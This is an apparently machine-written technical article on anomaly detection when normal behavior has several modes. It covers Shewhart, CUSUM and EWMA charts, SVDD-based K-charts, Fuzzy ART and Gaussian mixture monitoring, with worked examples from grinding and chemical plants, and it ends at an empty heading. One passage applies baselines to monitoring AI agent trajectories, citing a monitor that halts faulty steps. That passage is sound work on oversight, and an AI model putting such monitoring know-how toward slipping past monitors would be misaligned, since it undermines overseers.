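# Defining normal AI behavior when legitimate behavior takes many forms

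## Control charts, one-class learning and several kinds of normal

Anomaly detection is the search for observations that depart from what is normal for a system. Banks use it to find fraudulent payments, factories to find faulty products and security teams to find intruders. The people who build a detector usually have many records of normal operation and few or none of the trouble they are looking for, so they describe normal behavior and flag whatever departs from that description. The description is called the baseline, and the observations it is based on, which the builders presume to be normal, are called the reference data.

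Industrial statisticians have built baselines since the 1920s using control charts, which plot a measurement over time between two limits. In the 1990s, machine learning researchers took up a similar task called one-class learning, in which a program trains only on normal examples. Both methods work best when normal behavior takes one form and stays the same, but it often takes several forms and changes over time. A chemical plant, for example, runs at different temperatures for different products, and its equipment ages. Each distinct kind of normal behavior is called a mode. A baseline wide enough to cover every mode may also include faults, while a narrow one sets off alarms during legitimate work.

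### Control charts

Walter Shewhart developed the control chart while working on the quality of telephone equipment. Shewhart's 1926 paper *Quality Control Charts* starts from the fact that no manufacturer can make every unit of a product identical, because humidity and temperature fluctuate, machinery wears, and workers have good and bad days. In the paper, a product is controlled when it varies from one period to the next by no more than such chance causes would explain. Shewhart also used handwriting as an example. Nobody can write the same letter identically twenty times, but the copies vary within a range that is recognizably the writer's own.

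Statisticians now attribute this ordinary variation to common causes. An assignable cause is a specific change that someone can find and remove, such as a fouled heat exchanger or a faulty instrument. A process that shows only ordinary variation is in control. Control limits describe how a process behaves, while specification limits state what the customer wants. The textbook chapter *Process Monitoring* notes that the two are unrelated, so a process can be in control and still consistently turn out bad products.

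Zwetsloot, Jones-Farmer and Woodall (2023), in *Monitoring univariate processes using control charts*, divide charting into four phases: choosing and collecting data, studying reference data to estimate the baseline, watching new data, and revising the baseline as the process changes. They think most of the learning about a process happens while studying the reference data. An example from chip-making in *Process Monitoring* shows why. The data are thicknesses of a light-sensitive coating, measured in 25 samples of three silicon wafers each. The first calculation puts the limits for a sample's average at 179.6 and 220.1 ångströms. One sample, averaging 227.1, lies outside, and another lies close to the lower limit. If an inquiry traces both to something like a faulty sensor, the engineer drops them and recalculates, and the limits tighten to 182.2 and 216.7. An odd value alone does not justify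 dropping a sample, and Zwetsloot and colleagues warn that deleting valid data biases the estimates. The process is somewhat circular, because the engineer needs clean data to define what is normal and some idea of what is normal to clean the data. The engineer therefore has to go back and forth between the two, using knowledge of the process being monitored.

Shewhart charts usually have three-sigma limits, which lie three standard errors above and below the mean of the plotted statistic. If that statistic follows a normal distribution and the process is in control, 99.73% of points fall inside the limits, and about one point in 370 raises a false alarm. The average number of points up to an alarm, here 370, is called the average run length. It should be long while the process is in control and short once something has changed. Limits at two standard errors catch a change sooner but raise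 a false alarm about every 22 points. There is no mathematical reason to prefer three. If the statistic isn't normally distributed, Chebyshev's inequality guarantees only that at most about 11% of points from a stable process fall outside three-sigma limits. Zwetsloot and colleagues recommend that the user choose the run length by weighing the consequences of false alarms against those of missed ones. In one system for dengue-related mosquito counts, the designers set the time between false alarms at ten years.

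The usual arithmetic also assumes that each measurement equals a constant true value plus an independent random error, or x(k) = x* + e(k) for the k-th measurement. This assumption doesn't hold for a machine with two settings, which has two values of x*, or for a machine that ages, because its x* changes over time.

A Shewhart chart judges each point by itself, so it is slow to detect small, lasting shifts. Two later charts also use earlier readings. The cumulative sum chart (CUSUM) adds up deviations from a target T, subtracting a small allowance K each time and resetting any negative total to zero: C(k) = max[0, x(k) − (T + K) + C(k−1)], with a mirror-image sum for downward shifts. Random deviations largely cancel, while a persistent one accumulates until the sum crosses a limit H. The exponentially weighted moving average chart (EWMA) plots z(k) = λx(k) + (1 − λ)z(k−1), an average that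 gives older readings less and less weight. After a lasting shift of one standard error, a CUSUM with H at five standard errors takes 10.4 samples on average to raise an alarm, and an EWMA with λ = 0.25 takes 11, according to *Process Monitoring*. A three-sigma Shewhart chart takes about 44. The Shewhart chart is better at detecting isolated large outliers, and Zwetsloot and colleagues recommend running it alongside one of the other two.

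Many processes have several measurements that rise and fall together. Hotelling's T-squared statistic condenses them into one number. For a single new observation, MacGregor and Kourti (1995), in *Statistical Process Control of Multivariate Processes*, write it in the form

T² = (y − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (y − m)

where y is the list of new measurements, m the list of their target values (or reference means), and S the covariance matrix, a table of how much each measurement varies and how the measurements vary together. T² is the square of the Mahalanobis distance, which is the distance from the mean scaled by how much the reference data vary in each direction. With only one measurement, T² is the squared number of standard deviations from the mean.

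*Process Monitoring* also uses thirty samples from a wastewater plant to show what the joint statistic, T², adds to separate charts. Each sample has two measurements, the water's oxygen demand and its solids content, which usually rise and fall together. The eighth sample had the lowest oxygen demand, 9.0 milligrams per liter, and the highest solids content, 1,540. Neither value was outside the limits on its own chart, but the pair's T² was well above the 99% limit of 11.63, which no other sample exceeded. When the two measurements are plotted against each other, the in-control samples fill a narrow ellipse and the eighth lies far to one side. MacGregor and Kourti complained in 1995 that industry still relied almost entirely on separate charts. However, T² measures every observation from a single center, that of the ellipse.

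### One-class learning

An ordinary classifier learns to tell cats from dogs by training on pictures of both. One-class learning is for cases where examples of only one class, the target class, are available. Tax and Duin (2001), in *Uniform Object Generation for Optimizing One-class Classifiers*, describe the task as separating that class from everything else. Platt, Schölkopf and colleagues, in *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution*, aim to find a simple region such that the probability of a new normal point falling outside it is at most some small value chosen in advance. Their method fits a function that is positive inside the region and negative outside. A related method, support vector data description (SVDD), encloses the reference data in the smallest possible sphere, usually after a kernel transformation.

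*A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) gives these methods a shared definition of an anomaly. Let p(x) be the probability density of normal behavior, which is high where normal observations are common and low where they are rare. An anomaly is any observation x with p(x) at or below some cutoff. The detector estimates the smallest region that holds a share 1 − α of normal observations, where α is the share of normal observations the user is willing to flag. For a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and α = 0.05, the region runs from −1.96 to 1.96. Setting α = 0.0027 gives the three-sigma limits of a Shewhart chart, which is therefore a very simple one-class detector.

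The definition assumes that normal data occupy a small, bounded part of the space of possible observations, which Ruff and colleagues call the concentration assumption. Anomalies need not cluster anywhere, so the method does not model them. In practice the density is unknown, and the reference data used to estimate it may contain unnoticed anomalies, for instance because a machine had already begun to fail while engineers were recording it. The more of these anomalies there are, the more the estimated boundary shifts to include them.

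Most detectors produce an anomaly score, a number that measures how far an observation lies from the baseline. On a Shewhart chart, the score is the distance from the center line in standard errors. T² is also an anomaly score. The user sets a threshold and flags every observation that scores above it. The false-alarm rate is the share of normal observations above the threshold, and recall is the share of true anomalies above it. Lowering the threshold raises both or leaves them unchanged. Neither gives the share of alarms that are real, which also depends on how rare anomalies are. To compare detectors without fixing a threshold, researchers often report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the probability that a random anomaly scores higher than a random normal case, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Reference data are enough to estimate the false-alarm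 rate, but estimating recall and AUROC requires examples of real anomalies, which builders of one-class detectors tend to lack.

### Two modes under one baseline

Suppose a machine spends half its time in each of two settings. Its readings have a mean of 0 in the low setting and 10 in the high setting, with a standard deviation of 1 in both. An engineer who does not know about the settings, or ignores them, pools all the readings and computes one baseline.

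The pooled mean is 5. The pooled variance is 26, the sum of the variance within each setting, 1, and the variance between the setting means, 25, since each mean lies 5 from the center. The standard deviation is therefore about 5.1, which puts the three-sigma limits at 5 ± 15.3, or about −10.3 and 20.3.

| Reading | Distance from pooled mean, in pooled standard deviations | Pooled chart | Distance from nearer mode, in that mode's standard deviations | Separate charts |
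|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | no alarm | 0 | no alarm |
| 5 | 0 | no alarm | 5 | alarm |
| 14 | 1.8 | no alarm | 4 | alarm |
| 19 | 2.7 | no alarm | 9 | alarm |
| 21 | 3.1 | alarm | 11 | alarm |

A reading of 5 is five standard deviations from both modes, and a properly working machine would almost never produce it. On the pooled chart it sits exactly on the center line, so it looks as normal as a reading can. A reading of 19 is nine standard deviations above the high setting and also passes. The pooled limits span 30.6 units, against 12 for the two separate ranges of −3 to 3 and 7 to 13 combined. Islam and Carden (2026), in *Product-Aware Deep Autoencoders for Robust Process Monitoring in Multi-Product Cyber-Physical Systems*, call the extra room that pooling creates a "blind spot". The pooled chart also misses slow changes. If the low setting slips from 0 to 3, a chart for that setting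 alone raises an alarm after two readings on average, while the pooled chart would practically never raise one.

The pooled chart has a very low false-alarm rate. A normal reading would have to be more than ten standard deviations from its own mode to cross a limit, so an engineer who checks the chart against normal data alone will find nothing wrong with it.

A different threshold would help with one of these anomalies but not the other. If the engineer narrows the limits to −3 and 13, the reading of 19 raises an alarm, and only about one in 740 normal readings does. The original score already ranked 19 above nearly all normal readings, but the limits were too loose. Any threshold that catches anomalies near 5 would also flag nearly all normal readings, because those anomalies score close to 0 while normal readings score close to 1. The AUROC for such anomalies is about 0, compared with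 0.5 for guessing.

Pooling can also produce too many alarms, depending on how the engineer estimates the spread. Control-chart practice favors small samples taken close together, so that variation within a sample reflects only common causes. Suppose each sample consists of four readings from one setting. The standard deviation within samples is then 1, the standard error of a sample's average is 0.5, and the limits for averages are 3.5 and 6.5 around the overall mean of 5. Sample averages cluster around 0 and 10, so almost every sample raises an alarm. These alarms are a nuisance, but they at least alert the engineer to a problem with the baseline.

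Ruff and colleagues' definition handles this case correctly. The true density of normal readings is about 134,000 times higher at 0 than at 5, and the smallest region that holds 99.73% of them has two pieces, −3 to 3 and 7 to 13. The error came from fitting a single bell curve to data with two humps. A mixture model, which represents the reference data as a combination of several distributions, can recover the two pieces even if the readings aren't labeled by setting.

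The two-piece region still misses one kind of fault. If the machine reads 10 in the low setting, something is badly wrong, but 10 is an ordinary reading for the machine as a whole. Ruff and colleagues call such cases contextual anomalies. Their example is a mean daily temperature below freezing, which would be an anomaly in the Amazon rainforest but not in the Antarctic. Catching such anomalies requires a conditional baseline, which depends on known context such as the machine's setting, and a trustworthy record of that context.

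### Modes, individuals and drift

Normal behavior varies partly because systems have distinct modes. These are usually few, they recur, and each produces plenty of data. The solution is to separate them, sometimes before modeling begins. Zwetsloot and colleagues mention a vibration-monitoring project in which the analysts had to separate normal operation from maintenance and energy-saving periods, because they were interested only in vibration during operation.

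Differences between individuals are a separate problem, because there may be thousands of individuals with only a few observations each. Ruff and colleagues observe that in biomedical data, healthy people often differ from one another at least as much as they differ from patients. Suppose people's usual resting heart rates average 70 beats per minute with a standard deviation of 10, and each person's rate varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 3. Three-sigma limits for the whole population run from about 39 to 101. If a person whose usual rate is 55 has a rate of 75 one morning, that is almost seven personal standard deviations above their usual rate but still near the middle of the population's range. A baseline for each person would catch the change, but only after enough mornings to establish that person's usual rate.

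Drift is change over time in what is normal. If a machine's mean rises by a hundredth of a standard deviation per reading, it reaches the old upper limit after 300 readings, and from then on at least half of all readings raise alarms even though nothing has broken. Zwetsloot and colleagues suggest a rise in false alarms as one possible cue to re-examine the baseline. The engineer can then update it, but a slow fault may become part of the new normal. Drift may also introduce a mode absent from the reference data. Ruff and colleagues call an observation from such a new mode a novelty, and point out that the methods for detecting novelties are essentially the same as those for detecting anomalies. The user therefore cannot tell from an alarm alone whether to stop the machine or revise the baseline.

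The boundaries between these sources depend partly on what someone has recorded. In *Functional Mixture Regression Control Chart*, Capezza, Centofanti and colleagues (2024) studied how electrical resistance changes during spot welding of car bodies, as the metal heats and melts. They had 1,802 resistance curves from normal welds at one location. The shape of the curve varied with the wear of the electrode tips and with how often workers had dressed them (restored their surface), and these differences did not necessarily affect the quality of the weld. Capezza and colleagues note that traditional methods for monitoring curves assume a single in-control state. Wear looks like drift to someone who sees only the curves, but if the number of welds since the last dressing is also recorded, wear becomes a known condition and the baseline can depend on it.

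An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in steps, using tools such as a web browser, a file system or an email program. The full sequence of steps and tool calls on one task is its trajectory. An agent that serves many users and tasks shows all three sources of variety. Its modes are the types of task. Repairing a program, for example, involves reading and rewriting many files, while booking a trip involves almost none. The individuals are its users, who differ in their habits, the permissions they grant and what their files contain, so deleting two hundred files may be a weekly routine for one company and a disaster for another. Drift comes from new tools, instructions and kinds of request, and from replacement of the underlying model. Unlike wear in a machine, replacing the model can change the agent's behavior for every user on the same day.

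Reference data are also a problem. *TrajAD* (2026) treats anomaly detection in agent trajectories as a separate task, and the first obstacle it lists is the lack of datasets that contrast normal trajectories with anomalous ones. The monitor it describes checks a trajectory periodically and halts the agent at a faulty step before the next one begins, so that the agent can return to the error instead of starting over. Such a monitor has to judge unfinished runs, and the opening steps of a run may fit several kinds of task.

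## A roll-grinding machine with changing settings

A roll-grinding machine finishes the large steel cylinders that mills use to roll metal into sheets. It makes several passes in one grinding cycle, and the operator varies the grinding wheel's speed and its infeed, which is how far the wheel advances into the roll. Ordinary vibration differs between combinations of speed and infeed, so each combination may be a separate mode. The modes follow one another, and nothing in the vibration data marks where each one begins.

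In *A Comparison Study of Distribution-Free Multivariate SPC Methods for Multimode Data*, Grasso, Colosimo and colleagues (2014) used this machine to test two one-class methods as control charts. They wanted to detect chatter, a fault in which vibration grows as the surfaces of the wheel and roll become wavy, leaving marks on the roll.

An accelerometer on the wheel head measured vibration along one axis 2,000 times a second. A program cut the signal into one-second windows that overlapped by 90%, so a new observation arrived every tenth of a second. Each observation consisted of two features, the root mean square (RMS) and the kurtosis. RMS is the square root of the average squared reading, and measures how strong the vibration is. Kurtosis measures how much of the variation comes from rare, large swings. Gaussian noise has a kurtosis of 3, while a pure sine wave of the same strength has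 1.5. In earlier experiments, Grasso and colleagues had found that adding kurtosis to RMS improved the detection of chatter.

For reference data, the researchers ran the machine without chatter at four wheel speeds (680, 780, 830 and 1,100 revolutions per minute), each with infeeds of 0.01 and 0.02 millimeters. These eight combinations gave about 3,000 observations. To produce the fault, they made the wheel wavy and kept grinding as chatter developed, but only at 1,100 revolutions per minute and 0.01 millimeters. After each group of passes, they inspected the roll and counted the passes as faulty if they saw chatter marks.

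### From a sphere to a flexible boundary

The first method, the K-chart, is a control chart based on SVDD. In its simplest form, SVDD finds the smallest sphere that holds all the reference observations x(1), …, x(M). With two features, the sphere is a circle. For a sphere with center a and radius R, SVDD minimizes R² while keeping ‖x(j) − a‖² ≤ R² for every observation.

A single stray observation could make this circle much larger. To prevent that, each observation gets a slack variable ξ(j) ≥ 0, the amount by which its squared distance from the center may exceed R². A penalty C discourages slack:

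minimize R² + C Σ ξ(j), subject to ‖x(j) − a‖² ≤ R² + ξ(j)

With a high C the circle takes in nearly everything. A low C gives a smaller circle that leaves some observations out.

Lagrange multipliers turn this into the problem of choosing a weight w(j) for each observation. The weights add up to 1, each lies between 0 and C, and the center is the weighted average a = Σ w(j)x(j). The best weights maximize

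Σ w(j) x(j)·x(j) − ΣΣ w(j)w(k) x(j)·x(k)

Observations inside the circle have a weight of 0, those on its edge have a weight between 0 and C, and those outside have a weight of C. The observations with positive weights are called support vectors. Only they determine the boundary, so deleting any other observation would not change it.

A circle around two separate modes also encloses the empty space between them. The kernel transformation deals with this. The observations appear in the formula above only as inner products, such as x(j)·x(k), and a kernel function that measures similarity can replace each of these. The K-chart uses the Gaussian kernel

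K(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/S²)

which equals 1 when two observations are identical and approaches 0 as they move apart. S is the kernel width. The squared distance of a new observation z from the center then becomes the kernel distance

kd(z) = 1 − 2 Σ w(j)K(x(j), z) + ΣΣ w(j)w(k)K(x(j), x(k))

This is the chart's anomaly score. The last term is the same for every z, so the score is low when z lies near heavily weighted support vectors and high when it lies far from all of them. The boundary can bend around the data or break into separate pieces when plotted against the two original features.

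Grasso and colleagues took their design from *Improved design of kernel distance–based charts using support vector methods* (Ning and Tsung, 2013). They set C above 1. Because the weights add up to 1, none can reach C, so no reference observation falls outside the boundary and all slack is zero. They controlled false alarms with a separate threshold on the kernel distance. For a target of one false alarm per 100 observations, the threshold is the 99th percentile of the kernel distances in the reference data.

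### How the kernel width treats the gap between modes

The kernel width, S, determines whether the boundary encloses each mode separately or also covers the gap between them. The machine from the previous section has settings that average 0 and 10. If each setting is reduced to a single reference point, the two points each have a weight of one half by symmetry. With S = 2, the kernel distance is 0.50 at either setting and 1.50 at a reading of 5, so that reading lies far outside the boundary. With S = 10, the distance is 0.32 at the settings and only 0.13 at 5, so the midpoint counts as more normal than either setting. This reversal occurs when S exceeds about 6.4, a little under two thirds of the distance between the settings.

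As S grows further, the boundary approaches the original sphere. A tiny width is also a problem. Chaudhuri, Kakde and colleagues (2017) point out in *The Mean and Median Criterion for Automatic Kernel Bandwidth Selection* that every reference observation then becomes a support vector. The boundary fits the reference data so tightly that new normal observations raise alarms.

Without examples of faults, an engineer cannot choose the width S by testing which value catches the most faults. Tax and Duin proposed scattering artificial outliers evenly in and around the reference data. The share of these outliers that the boundary accepts shows how much space it covers, and this share generally rises with S. The share of reference observations that become support vectors estimates the false-alarm rate, and it generally falls as S rises. The K-chart procedure chooses the S that minimizes a weighted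 sum of these two shares.

This procedure doesn't use the number of modes, but the width it selects can determine how many modes the boundary separates. Chaudhuri, Sadek and colleagues (2018), in *The Trace Criterion for Kernel Bandwidth Selection for Support Vector Data Description*, found that a good width is harder to compute when the data form clusters. They compared six automatic rules for choosing the width on refrigerant data with four clusters. Three rules separated all four clusters, and the other three merged the two closest. On simulated data with two rings and a disk, one rule chose a width so small that the boundary accepted none of the points on the test grid.

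### Fuzzy ART

The second method is a neural network called Fuzzy ART (adaptive resonance theory), which sorts observations into categories as they arrive. Each feature is first rescaled to run from 0 to 1. For each category, the network stores the lowest and highest values of every feature so far, so with two features a category is a rectangle. A new observation joins the best-matching category if its rectangle can stretch to include the observation without exceeding a size limit. Otherwise, the observation goes to another category or starts a new one.

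The vigilance parameter ρ limits the size of each rectangle. With two features, a rectangle's width and height may add up to at most 2(1 − ρ). At ρ = 0.9 the limit is 0.2, which produces many small rectangles. At ρ = 0.5 the limit is 1, and a single rectangle may cover most of the data.

Grasso and colleagues used a tuning procedure that allows only one rectangle, although several small ones could describe several modes. They lowered the vigilance until all the training data fell into a single category, then lowered it further until the false-alarm rate on a second set of normal data reached the target. Lowering the vigilance steadily reduces the false-alarm rate when there is one category, but they knew of no training procedure that could control the rate with several. The resulting rectangle, which has slightly blunted corners, covers every mode and the space between them. This weakness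 comes from the tuning procedure, since the network can form many categories.

### Simulated faults

Grasso and colleagues first compared the methods on simulated processes with two features. Scenario A has two modes close together, and Scenario B has three well-separated modes. They included a T² chart, which measures distance from a single center. Its usual theoretical limit was set for one false alarm per 100 observations, but the chart averaged one per 198 in Scenario A and fewer than one per 10,000 in Scenario B. The distance between modes had inflated the covariance matrix, just as it inflated the pooled variance in the two-setting example.

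For the remaining tests, they set the T² limit from the reference data so that all three charts had nearly the same false-alarm rate. They trained the charts on 2,000 observations and repeated each test 1,000 times. The table gives the average number of observations until an alarm for some of the changes they simulated.

| Scenario and change | T² chart | Fuzzy ART | K-chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| B: no change | 102 | 102 | 102 |
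| B: one mode moves inward by 0.05 | 266 | 186 | 14 |
| B: one mode moves inward by 0.10 | 337 | 203 | 3.4 |
| B: one mode moves outward by 0.025 in each feature | 70 | 23 | 45 |
| B: variances triple in all modes | 14 | 9.6 | 4.3 |
| A: upper mode moves outward by 0.025 in each feature | 85 | 50 | 29 |
| A: lower mode moves outward by 0.025 in each feature | 62 | 48 | 81 |

The charts differ most when a mode moves inward, toward the others. Its readings then move deeper into the ellipse of the T² chart and the rectangle of Fuzzy ART, and both charts take longer to raise an alarm than they do when nothing is wrong. The K-chart needs 3.4 observations to detect the larger shift, which is three standard deviations of the affected mode. This is close to the best possible result, because only a third of the observations come from that mode. For a shift of 0.01, about a third of a standard deviation,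 the K-chart needs 88 observations, not many fewer than it takes to raise a false alarm.

The K-chart is slower than Fuzzy ART at detecting some outward shifts, and it is the slowest of the three when the lower mode in Scenario A moves outward. The kernel width may be part of the reason. In Scenario A the automatic procedure chose an S of about 0.31, which Grasso and colleagues thought might be slightly too large. The two modes are 0.22 apart, and by the two-point calculation above, the boundary begins to cover the midpoint between them at an S of about 0.14. In Scenario B the closest modes are 0.27 apart, and the corresponding threshold is about 0.17. The procedure chose 0.15 there, which is just small enough to leave the gap between those modes outside the boundary.

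### Chatter on the real machine

On the grinding data, the procedure set S at 0.0425, and the boundary split into two closed regions. The eight settings had produced only two distinct clusters of vibration. With thresholds set for one false alarm per 100 observations, the K-chart flagged 98.04% of the chatter observations and the T² chart flagged 63.73%. Fuzzy ART flagged 43.63%, because more than half of the chatter lay inside its rectangle. With thresholds set for one false alarm per 370 observations, the K-chart flagged the same share of the chatter, and the shares for the other two fell by at most two percentage points.

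Grasso and colleagues reported no false-alarm rate for new, chatter-free passes. They set the K-chart's threshold using the same observations they had used to fit its boundary, and a flexible boundary tends to fit its own reference data better than new data. The windows also overlap so much that 3,000 of them cover only about five minutes of grinding.

Even if the chart met its target on new data, false alarms would be frequent. With ten observations a second, one false alarm per 100 observations means one every ten seconds on average, and one per 370 means one every 37 seconds. Because neighboring windows share most of their data, these alarms would tend to come in bursts, so waiting for two or three in a row would remove few of them. A factory would probably need a much stricter limit. The K-chart's recall was the same at the stricter of the two tested limits, which is encouraging, but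 Grasso and colleagues did not test limits strict enough for continuous use.

### What the chart needs to know about the modes

According to Grasso and colleagues, one-class methods can be used without knowing in advance how many modes there are or when each occurs, and without first sorting the data into clusters. The calculation never used the fact that there were eight settings, but the engineers did when they chose combinations of speed and infeed that represented what operators do, ran the machine at each one, and checked the roll for chatter marks. If they had left out a setting whose vibration differed from the rest, the chart would have raised alarms throughout normal passes at that setting.

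A rare mode can cause the same problem even if the reference data include it. If the threshold is allowed to exclude 1% of the reference data, a mode that makes up less than 1% of the data could fall entirely outside it. Every normal observation in that mode would then raise an alarm, even though the overall false-alarm rate would still be on target.

The K-chart also misses contextual anomalies, because its only inputs are RMS and kurtosis, not wheel speed or infeed. If a fault at 680 revolutions per minute produced the same vibration as normal operation at 1,100, the chart would flag the faulty readings about once in 100, as often as it flags normal ones. Changing the kernel width would not help, because identical readings would still fall on the same side of the boundary. Grasso and colleagues could not have seen this failure in their experiment, because all the chatter occurred at a single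 setting.

*Learning a Normal World Model for Few-Shot Boundary-Calibrated Abnormality Detection* (2026) tests how context alone affects a model's anomaly score. The researchers gave their model a fixed window of normal sensor readings and changed only the operating condition recorded with it, which the model also takes as an input. The score barely changed when the new condition came from the same operating regime, but on two datasets it rose sharply when the condition came from a different one. A K-chart that used only the sensor readings would give the same score every time.

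The K-chart also ignores the order of observations, so it misses a machine that is stuck in one mode or runs its passes in the wrong sequence, since each reading still looks familiar. In the simulations, each observation came from a randomly chosen mode, whereas a real grinding pass stays at one setting for many windows. A fault that affects only one mode can't be detected until the machine next runs in that mode, so the delay of three or four observations in Scenario B may be much longer in a factory.

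A conditional baseline could catch readings that are normal for one mode but occur in another. Grasso and colleagues argue, however, that designing a separate chart for each cutting condition could take considerable work, and that outside knowledge of the modes is rarely available. On this machine, though, someone has to choose the speed and infeed, so recording them should be fairly easy. An engineer could add them to the K-chart as two more features and keep a single boundary. The 3,000 reference observations would then have to cover eight separate groups, averaging about 375 each, and an error in the recorded speed could make a normal reading look like a fault.

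## A chemical plant with several operating modes

The K-chart for the grinding machine drew its boundary without labeling any modes. Chemical engineers often model each mode separately, because a plant usually changes mode when someone orders a different product or rate of output. They commonly test their methods on the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulation of a real plant that J. J. Downs and E. F. Vogel published in 1993. It is still widely used, for instance in *Comparative Performance of Machine Learning Architectures for Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (2026).

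In the simulation, four gases (A, C, D and E) react to form two liquid products, G and H, and a byproduct. An inert gas also passes through. The plant has a reactor, a condenser, a separator, a compressor that recycles gas, and a stripper that purifies the product. The control system can adjust 12 variables, such as valve positions, and measures 41 others. Nineteen of those 41 are measurements of chemical composition, which the plant takes infrequently, so researchers often leave them out and sample the other 22 every three minutes.

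Downs and Vogel defined six modes. Modes 1, 2 and 3 produce G and H at fixed rates, in mass ratios of 50/50, 10/90 and 90/10. Modes 4, 5 and 6 use the same three ratios at maximum output. The original simulation has 20 disturbances, including a sudden change in the ratio of two feeds and a slow drift in reaction speed. A later extension has 28. Researchers know exactly when each disturbance begins, which the records of a real plant seldom show.

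### Why one principal-component model fails

The standard way to monitor dozens of correlated measurements is principal component analysis (PCA). It finds the directions in which the reference data vary most and keeps the first few, called principal components. If P is the matrix of those directions and x a reading with the mean subtracted, the reading's position along the components is t = Pᵀx, and its reconstruction from them is Pt. Two statistics then serve as anomaly scores:

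T² = Σ t(k)²/λ(k) and Q = ‖x − Pt‖²

where λ(k) is the variance of the reference data along component k. T² is Hotelling's statistic, computed here on the components alone. Q, also called the squared prediction error, is large when the measurements no longer move together in the usual way.

T² measures every mode from one center, so it has the same weakness as the pooled chart in the two-setting example. Q is less vulnerable. Liu argues in *Fault Detection and Isolation for Multimode Processes with Recursive Principal Component Analysis* that Q still works with several modes, provided the components capture all the ordinary variation and leave only measurement noise.

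That condition can fail when the relationships between measurements differ from mode to mode. *Kernel Methods for Monitoring Processes with Multiple Operating Modes* (Tan, 2020) gives an example with two variables and three modes. In one mode the second variable rises by 3 for every unit the first one rises, and in another it falls by 1. A rise of 1 in the first variable and a fall of 1 in the second is normal in the falling mode, but in the rising mode it puts the second variable four standard deviations from its expected value. A single PCA model has one set of directions for all the data. If it keeps one component, it gets the relationship wrong in at least one mode, and if it keeps both, Q is always zero.

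### A mixture with one component for each mode

Yu and Qin (2008), in *Multimode Process Monitoring with Bayesian Inference-Based Finite Gaussian Mixture Models*, replaced the single model with a mixture. They assumed that readings within each mode follow a Gaussian distribution, so the density of all normal readings is

p(x) = Σ π(i) g(x; m(i), S(i))

where π(i) is the share of readings that come from mode i, and g is a Gaussian density with that mode's mean m(i) and covariance matrix S(i).

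Nobody has to label the reference data by mode. The fitting algorithm starts from a guess at the parameters and repeats two steps. It first computes the probability that each reading came from each mode:

P(i | x) = π(i) g(x; m(i), S(i)) / Σ π(k) g(x; m(k), S(k))

It then recalculates each mode's mean, covariance and share, weighting every reading by these probabilities. It repeats the two steps until the estimates barely change. Yu and Qin used a version called the Figueiredo-Jain algorithm, which also chooses the number of modes by penalizing extra modes that improve the fit too little.

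To judge a new reading, the method computes P(i | x) for every mode and then the reading's squared Mahalanobis distance from each mode's center, using that mode's own covariance. Within a mode, these squared distances follow a chi-squared distribution, with as many degrees of freedom as there are measurements. The distribution turns each distance into F(i, x), the share of mode i's normal readings that lie closer to the center than x does. The final index is the average of these shares, weighted by the mode probabilities:

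index(x) = Σ P(i | x) F(i, x)

With a 99% limit, an index above 0.99 raises an alarm. In the two-setting example, where the settings average 0 and 10 with a standard deviation of 1, a reading of 2 almost certainly comes from the low setting. About 95% of that setting's readings are closer to 0, so the index is about 0.95 and doesn't raise an alarm. A reading of 5 is equally likely to have come from either setting, but its index is above 0.999999, so it raises an alarm.

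Yu and Qin compared the mixture with a single PCA model on a simple linear system, a simulated tank heater and the Tennessee Eastman process. They found that the mixture detected faults better than PCA and caught various kinds of fault early.

Separating the modes appears to bring a modest gain in more recent figures for the same plant. Islam and Carden used autoencoders, neural networks that compress a reading and then reconstruct it, and took the reconstruction error as the anomaly score. They trained one network on Modes 1, 3 and 5 together and three others on one mode each. Across 28 types of fault, the shared network had an AUROC of 0.68, and the separate ones averaged 0.72. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.46 to 0.53 with separate networks. Many of these faults evidently remain hard to detect even with the right mode's model.

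A mixture also assumes that the plant keeps using its modes in the same proportions. *A Particle Filter Based Dynamic Gaussian Mixture Model for Process Fault Detection*, a later paper by Yu, tests what happens when those proportions change. The 4,500 training readings came from three stages of operation with different combinations of modes. Mode 3 supplied 20% of the readings overall and Mode 6 supplied 24%, but in the second stage the plant ran only in those two modes, 60% and 40% of the time. The test used 100 normal readings from those two modes, followed by 200 readings with a slow drift in the reactions. A fixed mixture detected 86.5% of the faulty readings and flagged 8% of the normal ones. A mixture that Yu updated as the modes shifted detected 95.5% and flagged 2%, a difference of only six false alarms.

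Yu blames the fixed mixture's errors on its outdated description of how the plant operates. If modes are far apart, their shares barely affect the index, because a reading's distance from each mode is enough to identify which one it came from. However, Modes 3 and 6 make the same product ratio at different rates, so their readings may be close enough for the shares to matter.

### Assigning each reading to one mode

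A simpler method assigns each reading to its most probable mode and tests it against that mode alone. *A New Gaussian Mixture Model Based Bayesian Inferential Monitoring Framework* (2011) notes that most earlier work with Gaussian mixtures did this, and proposes weighting the modes by probability instead.

The two approaches differ where modes overlap. Suppose one mode averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1, another averages 9 with a standard deviation of 3, and both are equally common. A reading of 2.59 is slightly more likely to come from the first mode. It is 2.59 standard deviations from that mode's mean, just past the 99% limit, so strict assignment raises an alarm. A reading of 2.61 is further from the first mode's mean, but it is slightly more likely to come from the second mode. It is well inside that mode's limit, so strict assignment raises no alarm. The weighted index is about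 0.98 for both readings and raises no alarm for either.

Assigning a batch of readings to a mode is more reliable than assigning a single reading. In *PLS-based Similarity Analysis for Mode Identification in Multimode Manufacturing Processes*, Zheng, Qin and Wang split the data into half-hour windows of 50 readings. They scored each window's similarity to the current mode by comparing how process measurements predicted product composition and checking whether the average feed rates had shifted. They treated a score below 0.8 as a change of mode. When they switched the simulated plant from Mode 1 to Mode 3 after five hours, the score fell from above 0.9 to 0.49 in the first window after the switch. This method causes a delay, because a window must fill before anyone can assign it to a mode.

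Another way to assign readings is by the product labels in the plant's records, which Islam and Carden used to choose the autoencoder that scored each reading. In one test, they moved the plant to a different mode without changing the label. The autoencoders for the labeled modes detected every such change, while the shared autoencoder detected the change in two of nine runs. Islam and Carden treat these changes as stand-ins for attacks, but the same alarms would be false if the change was legitimate and someone forgot to update the label.

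### Transitions between modes

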